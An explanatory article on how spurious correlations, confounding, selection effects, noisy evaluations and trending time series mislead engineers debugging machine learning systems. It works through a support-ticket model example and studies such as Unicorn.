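# Spurious correlation and causal direction errors in debugging machine learning systems

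## What it means to find the cause of a machine learning failure

Debugging a machine learning system means finding out why it performs worse than it should and what change would fix it. Engineers usually start from performance data, which includes accuracy, loss (the error score that training is meant to lower), latency, error logs, user reports and the settings in force at the time. They look for a quantity that changes along with the failures, and often assume it is the cause. They may be relying on a spurious correlation, an association between two quantities that does not come from either one causing the other. Or they may be making a causal direction error, in which a causal link exists but they mistake the effect for the cause.

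Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer-support tickets by topic. Every week the team labels 400 tickets by hand and compares the labels with the model's answers. One week accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and in the same week the average ticket grows from 150 words to 260. Someone on the team concludes that the longer tickets caused the drop and proposes trimming the inputs. That may be right, but the same numbers fit several other explanations, and under most of them trimming would not recover any of the lost accuracy.

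### Where the fault can be

The team can look for the cause in many places. The data may contain wrong labels or lack some kind of ticket. Training may have used a bad setting. The serving software, which runs the finished model for users, may cut or garble its inputs. The evaluation may also be wrong, for example because the people who label tickets have changed their rules. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) lists bugs in the learning algorithm's code among the common causes of failure, along with badly chosen features, wrong parameter settings and noise in the training set. It adds that people find and fix the code bugs over time. That leaves the bugs in programs learned from data, which are faults in the data.

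A machine learning failure often has no faulty line of code behind it. A programmer can step through an ordinary program until a wrong value appears, but when a model that sorts support tickets files a refund request under "shipping", every multiplication that led to that answer may have been correct. The failure also doesn't stop the system. *Unicorn* (Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), a study of badly configured computer systems, points out that such systems keep running but perform worse. Outputs also vary at random. Many language models draw each word from a probability distribution, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting point give different models. One bad answer therefore proves little, so engineers compare failure rates, either between this week and last week or between one slice and another. A slice is a subset of test cases or traffic picked out by some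 property, such as language, input length or hardware.

Comparing rates yields many correlations. Iqbal and colleagues counted 53 configuration options and recorded 288 kinds of system event for one video-analysis pipeline. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which traces drops in performance to changes in the data, notes that a shift in a variable the model does not take as input can also hurt its performance, if that variable affects the features the model uses. *RADICE* (2025), a paper on diagnosing slowdowns in large systems, criticizes the usual ways of narrowing down the possible causes: correlation-based methods are inaccurate, and expert-based methods assume a complete knowledge of the system that the experts may not have.

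### Correlation and cause

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, distinguish two senses of correlation. In the broad sense, it is any observed relationship in which a change in one variable tends to coincide with a change in another. In the narrow sense, it is a particular measure, such as Pearson's coefficient, which gauges how closely a relationship follows a straight line. Debugging needs the broad sense because a model's failures may follow a pattern that a straight line describes badly. For example, the ticket model might perform equally well on all tickets up to 300 words and very badly on longer ones.

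Cause is hard to define, and Bell and Wang note that scientists still argue about its nature. A popular definition is based on intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what follows. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging*, A directly causes B if forcing A to take other values, while keeping everything else fixed, makes B more or less likely. This definition suits engineers because they want to know what to change.

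The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among the cases where X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x in every case. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecology paper, calls the first "observing" and the second "doing".

For the tickets, let X be length and Y a wrong answer. The team can calculate P(wrong | length = 500 words) from its logs as the share of 500-word tickets that got wrong answers. P(wrong | do(length = 500 words)) is the share of all tickets that would get wrong answers if the team brought every ticket to 500 words and left the customer, language and subject unchanged. The logs do not contain this second number. The two can differ when 500-word tickets are unlike the rest in something besides length that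 also affects the answers.

Writing down the intervention shows how vague the original suspicion about ticket length was. You could lengthen a ticket by adding quoted emails, repeated sentences or more detail about the problem, and each may affect the model differently.

Engineers can often intervene, for instance by removing one component while holding the rest fixed (an ablation) or by replaying logged inputs through an altered system. When a proper experiment isn't possible, an adjustment formula can sometimes recover the effect of an intervention from observed data, as Siebert (2022) explains in *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*. Siebert's search found only 25 software engineering papers, published between 2010 and 2022, that applied Pearl's method and produced an estimate. Sixteen of them dealt with locating faults and four with performance.

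### Causal graphs

Whether observing X and intervening on X lead to the same conclusion about Y depends on what else affects X and Y, which a causal graph can show. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and a missing arrow represents the claim that one variable has no direct effect on the other. The arrows have to come from knowledge of the system because data alone often cannot determine them. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide for anthropologists, warns that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations.

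A confounder is a common cause of the suspected cause and the outcome:

length ← new customer → errors

Suppose an insurance firm signed up that week. Its staff write long tickets about claims and policies, which barely appear in the training data. Ticket length and errors rise together, though neither affects the other. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as removing the arrow that points into the variable someone sets and leaving everything else in place. Trimming the tickets means the customer no longer determines their length, but the errors remain because the customer still determines the subject matter.

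A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect:

length → truncation → errors

Suppose the serving software drops everything after the 300th word of a support ticket, and customers tend to put their request at the end. Ticket length is then a cause of the model's failures. Cutting off the ends of long tickets would lose the same text, so the obvious repair is to raise the limit. An engineer who compared truncated tickets only with other truncated tickets would be holding the mediator, truncation, fixed and could wrongly conclude that length isn't a cause.

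People mix up mediators and confounders. Siebert retells a well-known case from medicine in which historical records seemed to show that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients more intensively. Siebert calls that level of care a confounding factor, but if asthma was the reason for the extra care, then the care is a mediator, and asthma did reduce deaths in those records through the treatment. It would be a mistake to conclude that asthmatics need less care.

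A collider is a common effect of two variables:

length → review queue ← errors

Suppose the company sends human reviewers every very long ticket and every ticket that drew a complaint about a wrong answer. A team that studies only this review queue will find that nearly all the short tickets in it are errors, because short tickets enter it only through complaints, while many of the long ones are fine. Length will seem to protect against errors, even though there may be no association in the full traffic. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can bias a comparison if the analyst fails to condition on it, whereas a collider can do so if the analyst does condition on it. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with a given value of it, or comparing cases within each value, so studying the queue alone conditions on whether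 a ticket was sent to review.

### Correlated, but not because X causes Y

If ticket length is correlated with errors but doesn't cause them, something else must explain the correlation. Reichenbach's common cause principle gives some of the possible explanations. *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* states the principle this way: when two variables X and Y are statistically dependent, X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable causes both. The paper adds that conditioning on a common effect of two variables can make them dependent. A finite sample can also show a correlation between variables that are independent.

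- Chance, or a shared trend. With 400 labelled tickets a week, a gap of three points or more turns up in nearly one pair of weeks in five even if nothing about the model or its traffic has changed. Over longer stretches, any two series that both drift will correlate: tickets get longer year by year, and a model trained once goes stale.
- Selection of cases. The sample comes from a review queue, a complaints folder or some other place where both length and errors affect what gets in.
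- A common cause, such as the new insurance customer.
- Errors causing length. The model sends a ticket to the wrong department, the customer writes back with the whole earlier exchange quoted underneath, and the reply enters the logs as a longer ticket.

When misrouting makes tickets longer, the correlation between routing errors and ticket length comes from a real causal link, so it is not spurious. The team's mistake is to think that long tickets cause the errors. Trimming the tickets would therefore not improve routing, although fixing the routing errors would make tickets shorter.

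Several of these explanations can be true at once. Truncation may cause errors, which lead to longer replies, which lead to more truncation. A standard causal graph can't contain loops, but the team can still represent this one by treating each week's values as separate variables: length this week → errors this week → length next week.

### Shortcuts, false links and a disputed term

In machine learning research, "spurious correlation" usually refers to something a model has learned, and only occasionally to something an engineer believes about the model. A spurious correlation in the training data that a model relies on is called a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the running example of a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the model can score well in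 training by relying on the background. It then fails on a landbird in front of a lake.

An engineer can draw a false link from performance data even when the system under study uses no shortcut. Iqbal and colleagues measured a system whose throughput (work completed per unit of time) rose with cache misses, which occur when a processor does not find data in its fast memory and has to fetch it from slower memory. More misses should slow a system down, but cache misses were the most influential term in a regression model fitted to the data. The caching policy had changed automatically during the measurements, and within each policy throughput fell as misses rose.

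The example is deliberately simple. The same paper also argues that models built on correlations transfer poorly to new hardware, but one of its measurements is weak evidence for this. The rank correlation between the models' coefficients on one device and another was 0.07 for ordinary regressions and 0.49 for causal models, with p-values of 0.73 and 0.76, so neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

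A shortcut is a real cause of a model's errors, whereas with a false link, the suspected cause did not produce the failure. Water in the background does not make a bird a waterbird, so the correlation is spurious as a fact about birds. But placing the same landbird in front of a lake can change the answer of a model with this shortcut, so an engineer who blames the background for the model's error is right. An engineer who blamed low throughput on too few cache misses would be drawing a false link.

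The word "confounder" adds to the confusion because many machine learning papers use it for any misleading feature. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), for example, advises developers to ensure that "confounders vary across cases in every class", and counts surgical instruments that tend to accompany certain procedures among them. In the bird example, this loose usage would make the background the confounder, whereas in the causal sense the confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which on the survey's graph determine both where the bird lives and which label it gets. The model should rely on those characteristics. The survey recommends calling the misleading feature a "shortcut" and keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning, which seems clearly right.

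Researchers agree less on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises from coincidence or a third variable. Some recent work uses this meaning, such as *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which is about the stored memories of AI agents. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. *UNMASK* (2026) requires only that the label and an attribute depend on each other in the training data, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). A true cause of the label would also meet this condition, and the paper uses causal analysis only later, to check whether the model relies on the attribute. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, quote the statistical meaning and then define the term through attributes that are "non-predictive" of the label.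 *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses relevance to the task as the test, and rejects strength because a spurious correlation may be perfect. For example, if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious.

Bell and Wang coded 287 papers by hand according to the reasons they gave for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could give more than one. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal reason. More papers cited failure to generalise to new data (44%), irrelevance to the task (36%), harm (28%), or departure from how a human would do the task (18%).

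The same correlation can count as spurious by one criterion but not by another. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups are correlated with toxic text, and Bell and Wang regard that association as stable and not spurious. A filter that relies on it will still penalise innocent mentions, which is enough reason to reject it as harmful. Conversely, tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. That correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model could predict the tides from the light fairly well. This may be enough for prediction, but it doesn't help someone who wants to change the outcome, as an engineer with a failing system does.

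## Correlations with no causal link: chance, shared trends and selected cases

Two quantities in performance data can be strongly correlated even when neither affects the other and no third factor affects both. Chance, shared trends and the selection of cases can each produce such a correlation.

### False alarms across many slices

Suppose the team that runs the ticket model tests every slice of its traffic for unusually low accuracy and investigates any slice with a p-value below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the observed one if the slice is really no worse than normal. A healthy slice therefore sets off a false alarm with probability α = 0.05 and passes with probability 1 − α. If all k slices are healthy and the tests are independent, they all pass with probability (1 − α)^k, so

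P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − α)^k

With 40 slices, the probability of no false alarms is 0.95^40, or about 0.13, so the probability of at least one is about 87%. The average number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2.

Forty slices is a modest number, since four properties with ten values each give 40, and combining the properties two at a time adds another 600. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which describes a tool that searches for slices where a model does badly, warns that on a small sample most slices contain few examples, so many apparent problems arise by chance. An engineer who scrolls past 40 charts and tests only the worst-looking one can be misled by chance in the same way, because picking that chart meant comparing all 40.

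Slices of real traffic also overlap, so the tests aren't independent. Tickets in Spanish, tickets from Mexico and tickets that arrive in the evening may be largely the same tickets. The average number of false alarms is still two, but they come in clusters. Three alarms that share most of their tickets can look like three confirmations of one fault.

### Why the worst slice improves after any fix

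Now suppose the team has 20 slices of 100 test cases each, and the true accuracy in every slice is 80%. The standard error of a slice's score, which measures how far the score typically strays from the true value, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the centre, so the worst slice will score about 72.5%. The best will score about 87.5%. The team sees a gap of 15 points between slices that are equally good. If someone tests the worst slice as though it were the only one, the p-value comes out at about 0.03.

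The team then adds training examples for that slice and measures it again on 100 new cases. Even if the new examples did nothing, the slice will now score 80% on average, an apparent gain of 7.5 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It can also hide harm, since a change that lowered the slice's true score by 3 points would appear, on average, to have raised it by 4.5.

Real slices differ in true accuracy, so only part of a low-scoring slice's shortfall is bad luck. If true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, equal to the standard error, then on average a slice that scores 72.5% has a true accuracy of about 76%, and half of its shortfall would disappear on a retest without any fix. The simplest protection is to retest the slice on new cases before changing anything, and to measure any improvement from that second score.

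### Fewer false alarms, more missed faults

The oldest remedy for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each p-value must fall below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the slices overlap, but it also makes real faults harder to detect. Suppose one of the 20 slices has a true accuracy of 70% and the team has 100 cases from it. A single test at the 5% level would detect the fault roughly three times in four, but the correction reduces this to less than two times in five.

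A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged slices. It suits a team that is willing to investigate ten slices and find that one is fine. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual method. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* compares it with α-investing, which tests slices in order and draws on an error budget that grows with each discovery. α-investing helps if the slices most likely to have problems are tested early.

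Testing a slice on fresh data avoids the problem of choosing and testing it on the same cases. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, searches one part of the data and tests what it finds on another. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. It also corrects for multiple tests, because the search may produce many subgroups to test. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test, however. If the team splits a slice of 100 cases evenly, the test has only 50, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 5.7.

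Engineers can also repeat a run with different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random number generator, and average the scores. This takes more computing time, and averaging can hide a fault that appears only with some seeds. If one training run in ten collapses from 80% accuracy to 20%, the average falls to 74%, which looks like a small weakness in all ten, so it helps to look at the individual runs before averaging them.

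### Noise in language model evaluations

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise in a benchmark score. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains one set of questions rather than another equally suitable set. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

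Averaging over repeated answers reduces the prediction variance but not the data variance. To reduce the data variance, an evaluator needs more questions or a paired comparison, which compares two models' results on the same questions, one question at a time. Pairing helps because models of similar ability tend to do poorly on the same questions.

The gains can be large. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. For a model with 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 points. To compare two models, Wang multiplies this by √2, because both scores are noisy, and by 1.96 for the 5% significance level. That gives the 11 points in the first row below.

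| How the evaluator compares two models | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged over repeated answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over repeated answers | 2–4 points |

Wang analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise, which is why averaging helps so much. All the benchmarks score answers for correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of evaluation. The analysis also does not account for related groups of questions.

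Scores on very small benchmarks vary even more by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed. One set, AIME'24, has 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation, because if a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points. The larger numbers probably describe the gap between a model's best and worst runs, which is still big enough to make a comparison based on one run of each model unreliable.

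Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. They also re-evaluated several models that other groups had made by further training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The gains on AIME'24 were no larger than the starting model's variation between seeds. The extra training may still have helped, since 30 problems are too few to detect a small gain, but this result leaves little support for the improvements those groups reported.

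Averaging several answers per problem reduces noise about as much as theory predicts. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on 30 AIME problems, each averaged over 32 answers per problem. Across three sampling seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points. Averaging 32 answers should divide prediction noise by √32, or about 5.7, so a single-run standard deviation of 5 points would shrink to 0.9. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and averaging does not reduce the data noise from having only 30 problems.

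All these figures describe a finished model. Retraining the model adds another source of noise, which matters when an engineer compares two training recipes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed, which affected some starting weights and the order of the data. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error for the 1,000-item benchmark, which was 3.4 points either way. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve. The three training runs in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* varied by only 0.3 points, so a team has to measure this noise for its own recipe.

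Repeating the training of a large model is often too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise from the variation among the last few checkpoints, or saved copies, of a single run. Wang points out that judging noise from a training curve misses data noise entirely, because every checkpoint answers the same questions.

### Telling a real drop from noise

Engineers often need to know whether a change to the serving software has made a model worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired method based on McNemar's 1947 test. The method excludes questions on which the old and new versions agree. Among the rest, b is the number that only the old version got right, and c the number that only the new version got right. If the versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and b should be close to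 half of b + c.

For the ticket model, the team could give the same 400 tickets to the old and new versions. Suppose the new version gets 16 tickets wrong that the old one got right, and 4 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 12 tickets, or 3 points. The probability of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.6%, so the drop is probably real. A 3-point gap between samples of 400 tickets from two different weeks would be weak evidence. But the paired test can detect only a change in the system. If the customers have changed, both versions will do equally badly on the new tickets.

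Kübler and colleagues tried the method on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 25,282 benchmark questions. They began with four changes that in theory should make no difference: running the same command again, switching to other serving software, using one processor instead of eight, and using an older type of processor. Rounding errors still changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions (about 330 to 700). Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points, and the tests correctly flagged none of the changes. An engineer who searched the changed answers for a cause would find many new failures that were only harmless noise.

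The number of changed answers doesn't show whether the changes helped or hurt. When the researchers stored the model's weights and intermediate results in 8-bit numbers to save computation, 8.7% of the scores changed but accuracy stayed the same. When they used 8-bit numbers for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, 9.0% changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.000017 for that drop. If an analyst treats the paired scores as independent, the estimated error can be more than twice as large as it should be, and real faults can then be mistaken for noise.

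The paper's best-known claim, that the tests can detect a drop of 0.3 points, needs some caution. It is based on the 8-bit attention setting in a larger model, where the smallest of three p-values was 0.025. The table includes 17 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.003. Stronger evidence for the drop is that the same setting clearly harmed the smaller model.

### Shared trends

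All the noise described so far shrinks as a team collects more data, but more data may not help with quantities that drift. During a training run, the loss falls while the log file grows, and the correlation between them can come close to −1 although neither affects the other. Quantities that drift over calendar time can be correlated for the same reason.

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the statistician Udny Yule compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. The correlation over the 46 years was 0.95. If the true correlation were zero, the usual formula would give a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value is 6.45 times that, so the odds against it would be many millions to one.

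Yule thought the correlation between the death rate and the proportion of church marriages meant nothing, although someone with enough ingenuity could credit the progress of science with both declines. He also found it unsatisfying to call time a common cause, because time does not itself lower death rates. The mistake lay in the formula, which assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's. The proportion of church marriages fell for years at a stretch, so 46 consecutive years contained far less information than 46 independent observations.

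He illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a very short stretch, each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if both are moving the same way and close to −1 if they are moving in opposite ways. An observer who sees only a short stretch will nearly always find a correlation close to +1 or −1 instead of the full-cycle value of zero.

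Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often unrelated series appear to be related. They generated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. With 50 values in each series, they found a relationship significant at the 5% level in 76 of 100 simulations. When they regressed one random walk on five unrelated ones, they found a significant relationship in 96 of 100.

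Granger and Newbold's remedy is to correlate changes instead of levels, by subtracting each value from the next. This reduced the false findings for single pairs from 76 to 8 in 100. They also cite a regression of British consumption on two economic variables for 1947 to 1962. The corrected R², which estimates the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes, so the variables accounted for none of the variation in the changes.

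Longer series don't solve the problem. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs with 2,000 steps each. The ordinary correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5 for 39.7% of the pairs, and it was about as widely spread as with 100 steps. They also tried rank correlations, which use only the order of the values. Spearman's rank correlation exceeded 0.5 for 36.8% of pairs, and the standard test at the 5% level gave a false positive about 94% of the time. At this length, the test's threshold for significance is a Spearman correlation of 0.044, but for random walks it should be about 0.81. In a companion paper, *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026), they found that the problem persists for distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships.

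Suppose the average ticket grows by 2 words a week for a year because a new contact form has no length limit, while accuracy falls by 0.1 points a week because the company keeps renaming its products. Average ticket length also varies randomly by about 10 words from week to week, and an accuracy score based on 400 tickets varies by about 1.5 points. Over 52 weeks, the correlation between length and accuracy will be about −0.67. The expected correlation between their week-to-week changes is zero, because each trend adds the same constant to every change and a constant cannot produce a correlation.

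Correlating week-to-week changes can also hide a real cause. Suppose instead that longer tickets do lower accuracy, by 0.05 points for each extra word. The trends would look the same, but the changes would have a correlation of only about −0.32, because most of the weekly variation in accuracy comes from the small sample. With only a year of data, the team could easily miss the effect.

Granger and Newbold did not think differencing would always solve the problem. When they added independent noise to their random walks, tests on the changes gave false findings about twice as often as they should have. Accuracy measured on a small weekly sample contains this kind of noise. Granger and Newbold suggested analysing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. Both analyses can still miss a real dependence. In an example from Xie and Zhu, each step of one walk depends entirely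 on the square of the other's step, yet the correlation between the steps is zero and the walks look no more correlated than independent ones.

### Selected cases

Two unrelated faults can be correlated in a log that contains only failures. Engineers naturally start from the failures because they have to explain them.

Suppose a system has two faults, A and B, which occur independently, each in 10% of runs. Either one is enough to make a run fail, and nothing else does. A thousand runs would then look like this:

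| | With fault B | Without fault B |
|---|---|---|
| With fault A | 10 runs, all failed | 90 runs, all failed |
| Without fault A | 90 runs, all failed | 810 runs, none failed |

Across all runs, fault A occurs in 10 of the 100 runs with fault B and in 90 of the 900 without it, which is 10% in both cases. A appears in 100 of the 190 failed runs, or 53%. It appears in 10% of the failed runs with B and in 100% of those without B, because a run without B could have failed only through A. The correlation between the two faults is zero across all runs and −0.9 among the failed runs.

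An engineer who sees only the log may think that B protects against A and hesitate to repair B. If the team repairs B anyway, failures fall from 190 to 100, and A now appears in all of them instead of in 53%. A still occurs in 100 runs out of 1,000, but its larger share of the failures may make it look as though the repair has made it more common.

In a causal graph, failure is a collider (A → failure ← B), and collecting only failures conditions on it. The effect weakens when runs can also fail for other reasons. If a third independent fault causes failures in 10% of runs, A appears in 10% of the failures with B and 53% of those without it, so B still seems to protect against A, but less strongly.

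This effect is called Berkson's paradox, after Berkson's 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. A fourfold table has two rows and two columns, like the one above. Two diseases can appear related among hospital patients because each affects who gets admitted. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* traces the bias to the way different hospitalization rates combine, and concludes that researchers can avoid it by choosing suitable patients and controls. The same concern arose over the association between smoking and lung cancer among hospital patients, which unequal admission rates could in principle have produced, but that association held in a wider sample. Possible selection is a reason to check a wider sample, where the association may well persist.

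User complaints select cases the same way as the review queue that made long tickets look safer. If people complain mainly about wrong answers and slow ones, slow responses will look more accurate than fast ones in the complaints folder, and a team that reads only that folder could decide to give the model more time for no good reason.

Selection can also happen before anyone examines the logs. Suppose a team tries many combinations of training settings and deletes the runs that become unstable. Runs with high learning rates, which make each training step larger, survive mainly when they also use a long warm-up, a gradual increase in step size at the start. The two settings will be correlated among the surviving runs, although the team chose them independently. If long warm-up also improves the final score, high learning rates will appear to contribute to the improvement.

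The team can avoid this problem by recording successes as well as failures. In the example with two faults, none of the 810 successful runs has fault A, compared with 53% of the failures, which correctly suggests that A is a possible cause. To save storage, the team could keep all 190 failures but only a random tenth of the successes, about 81 runs, and count each stored success ten times. In the reconstructed table, fault A is again equally common with and without fault B. For complaints, the equivalent is for the team itself to check a random sample of all responses for errors, including those that no one complained about.

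## Confounding: a third variable that drives both

A team that logs every request can still misread a comparison if a third variable (a confounder) affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. A confounder can even make the better of two systems look worse.

### A comparison that reverses

Suppose the support company also runs a chat assistant and has two versions of it in service. A request counts as hard if more than ten messages come before it in the same session, because the assistant then has to keep track of all of them. In one week each version answers 1,000 requests:

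| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 810 of 900 correct (90%) | 93 of 100 correct (93%) |
| Hard requests | 50 of 100 correct (50%) | 495 of 900 correct (55%) |
| All requests | 860 of 1,000 correct (86%) | 588 of 1,000 correct (58.8%) |

The new version does better on both easy and hard requests, yet its overall accuracy is 27.2 points lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. It arises here because overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests, and the new version answered nine times as many hard ones as the old version.

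Suppose the mix differs because the company's routing software sends most requests from long sessions to the new version, which can take in more text. Difficulty is then a confounder:

version ← difficulty → correct answers

Siebert calls a route like this a backdoor path. To block it, the team compares the versions at each level of difficulty and then averages the results with the same weights for both. This is the adjustment formula:

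P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the version, y is a correct answer, z is the difficulty, and Σ_z means adding up over the levels of difficulty. The raw accuracy in the bottom row of the table uses the weights P(z | x), the mix that each version happened to receive. The formula uses P(z), the mix among all 2,000 requests, which is half easy and half hard:

- Old version: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%
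- New version: 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 55% = 74%

These numbers estimate how accurate each version would be if it answered every request. The new version's 27-point deficit has become a 4-point lead, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, and half of the old version's adjusted score depends on only 100 hard requests. The logs are therefore good evidence against a large deficit but only weak evidence that the new version is better.

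The formula also works only if each version has handled some requests of each kind, a condition Siebert calls positivity. If the router had sent every hard request to the new version, the logs would contain no results for the old version on hard requests. Another assumption is that which version answers one request doesn't affect the result of another. That would fail if the two versions shared processors and the new one slowed the old one so much that its answers timed out.

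### When adjusting hides the harm

Now keep the table but change how the requests got there. The company assigns each customer to a version at random when a session starts. The new version asks so many follow-up questions that most of its requests come late in long sessions:

version → difficulty → errors

Difficulty is now a mediator, because the new version increases it. Chance alone determines which version a customer gets, so there is no backdoor path to block, and the raw figures of 86% for the old version and 58.8% for the new one are the right comparison. Moving every customer to the new version would lower accuracy by about 27 points. An engineer who applied the adjustment formula anyway would report 74% for the new version against 70% for the old and recommend the release.

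The breakdown by difficulty is still useful for planning a repair. If the new version kept its accuracy on each kind of request but sessions returned to the old mix of requests, it would score 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 55% = 89.2%. By this estimate, it gains 3.2 points by answering better and loses 30.4 by lengthening sessions, so the team should shorten sessions before it considers discarding the model. The calculation assumes that nothing else, such as an unusually complicated problem, both lengthens sessions and causes errors.

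No statistical test on this table can show which verdict is right, because the numbers are the same in both cases. The team has to find out how requests reached each version. Timing often helps, because a session's length before the router chose a version can't be an effect of that choice, while any length added afterwards can be. If the router favours long sessions and the new version also prolongs them, the team should adjust for session length at the moment of routing, but not for any length added later.

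### Unicorn: a causal graph for configuration faults

Reversals also occur in real performance data. In the caching example from Iqbal and colleagues, throughput rose with cache misses across all the measurements but fell as misses increased under each caching policy. They treat the policy as a confounder, which is right if something other than cache misses made it change. They say only that the system's resource manager may change the policy "based on some criteria". If the number of misses was one of those criteria, the policy was partly a mediator, and splitting the data by policy would remove some of the effect of misses on throughput.

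Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in their paper on *CADET*, an earlier tool. Latency rose with a setting that lets the graphics processor borrow more memory. But when they split the data by the amount of swap memory (disk space used as extra memory), latency fell as the setting increased. They also say the setting affects latency through swap memory, which would make swap memory a mediator. If that were the only route, splitting the data should have made the association disappear, not reverse.

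Unicorn, the 2022 system, estimates the causal graph from measurements. Its main example is DeepStream, a pipeline that detects and tracks objects in video, here from eight camera streams. The researchers measured 2,461 configurations on two kinds of Nvidia Jetson, a small computer that runs models on devices such as cameras and robots.

When an engineer reports a fault such as low throughput, Unicorn proceeds as follows:

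1. It measures 25 configurations and starts from a graph that links all the variables, except where the engineer has ruled out a link. Low throughput, for instance, can't change a configuration setting.
2. It deletes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, or independent among cases with the same values of other variables.
3. For each remaining link whose direction is unclear, it checks whether a simple hidden common cause could account for the link. If not, it picks the direction that leaves less unexplained randomness. This is a rule of thumb that a real system need not obey.
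4. It estimates how strongly each setting affects throughput, then measures a new configuration, concentrating on the settings with the largest estimated effects.
5. It updates the graph and repeats the process until the fault is gone or the measurement budget runs out.

The researchers tested Unicorn on DeepStream, three other machine learning systems, a video encoder and a database. They labelled a configuration faulty if its latency or energy use was worse than that of 99% of configurations, and found 494 faults. Only two had a single root cause, while 411 had five or more. An engineer who stops at the first setting that makes a difference would usually leave most of the causes in place.

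CBI, DD, EnCore and BugDoc are debugging methods that look for settings associated with failures. In ten comparisons with these methods on latency or energy faults, Unicorn's repairs improved the faulty measure by 62% to 88%, which was 8 to 23 percentage points more than the best of the four each time. For DeepStream's latency faults, the improvement was 88%, against 79% for BugDoc.

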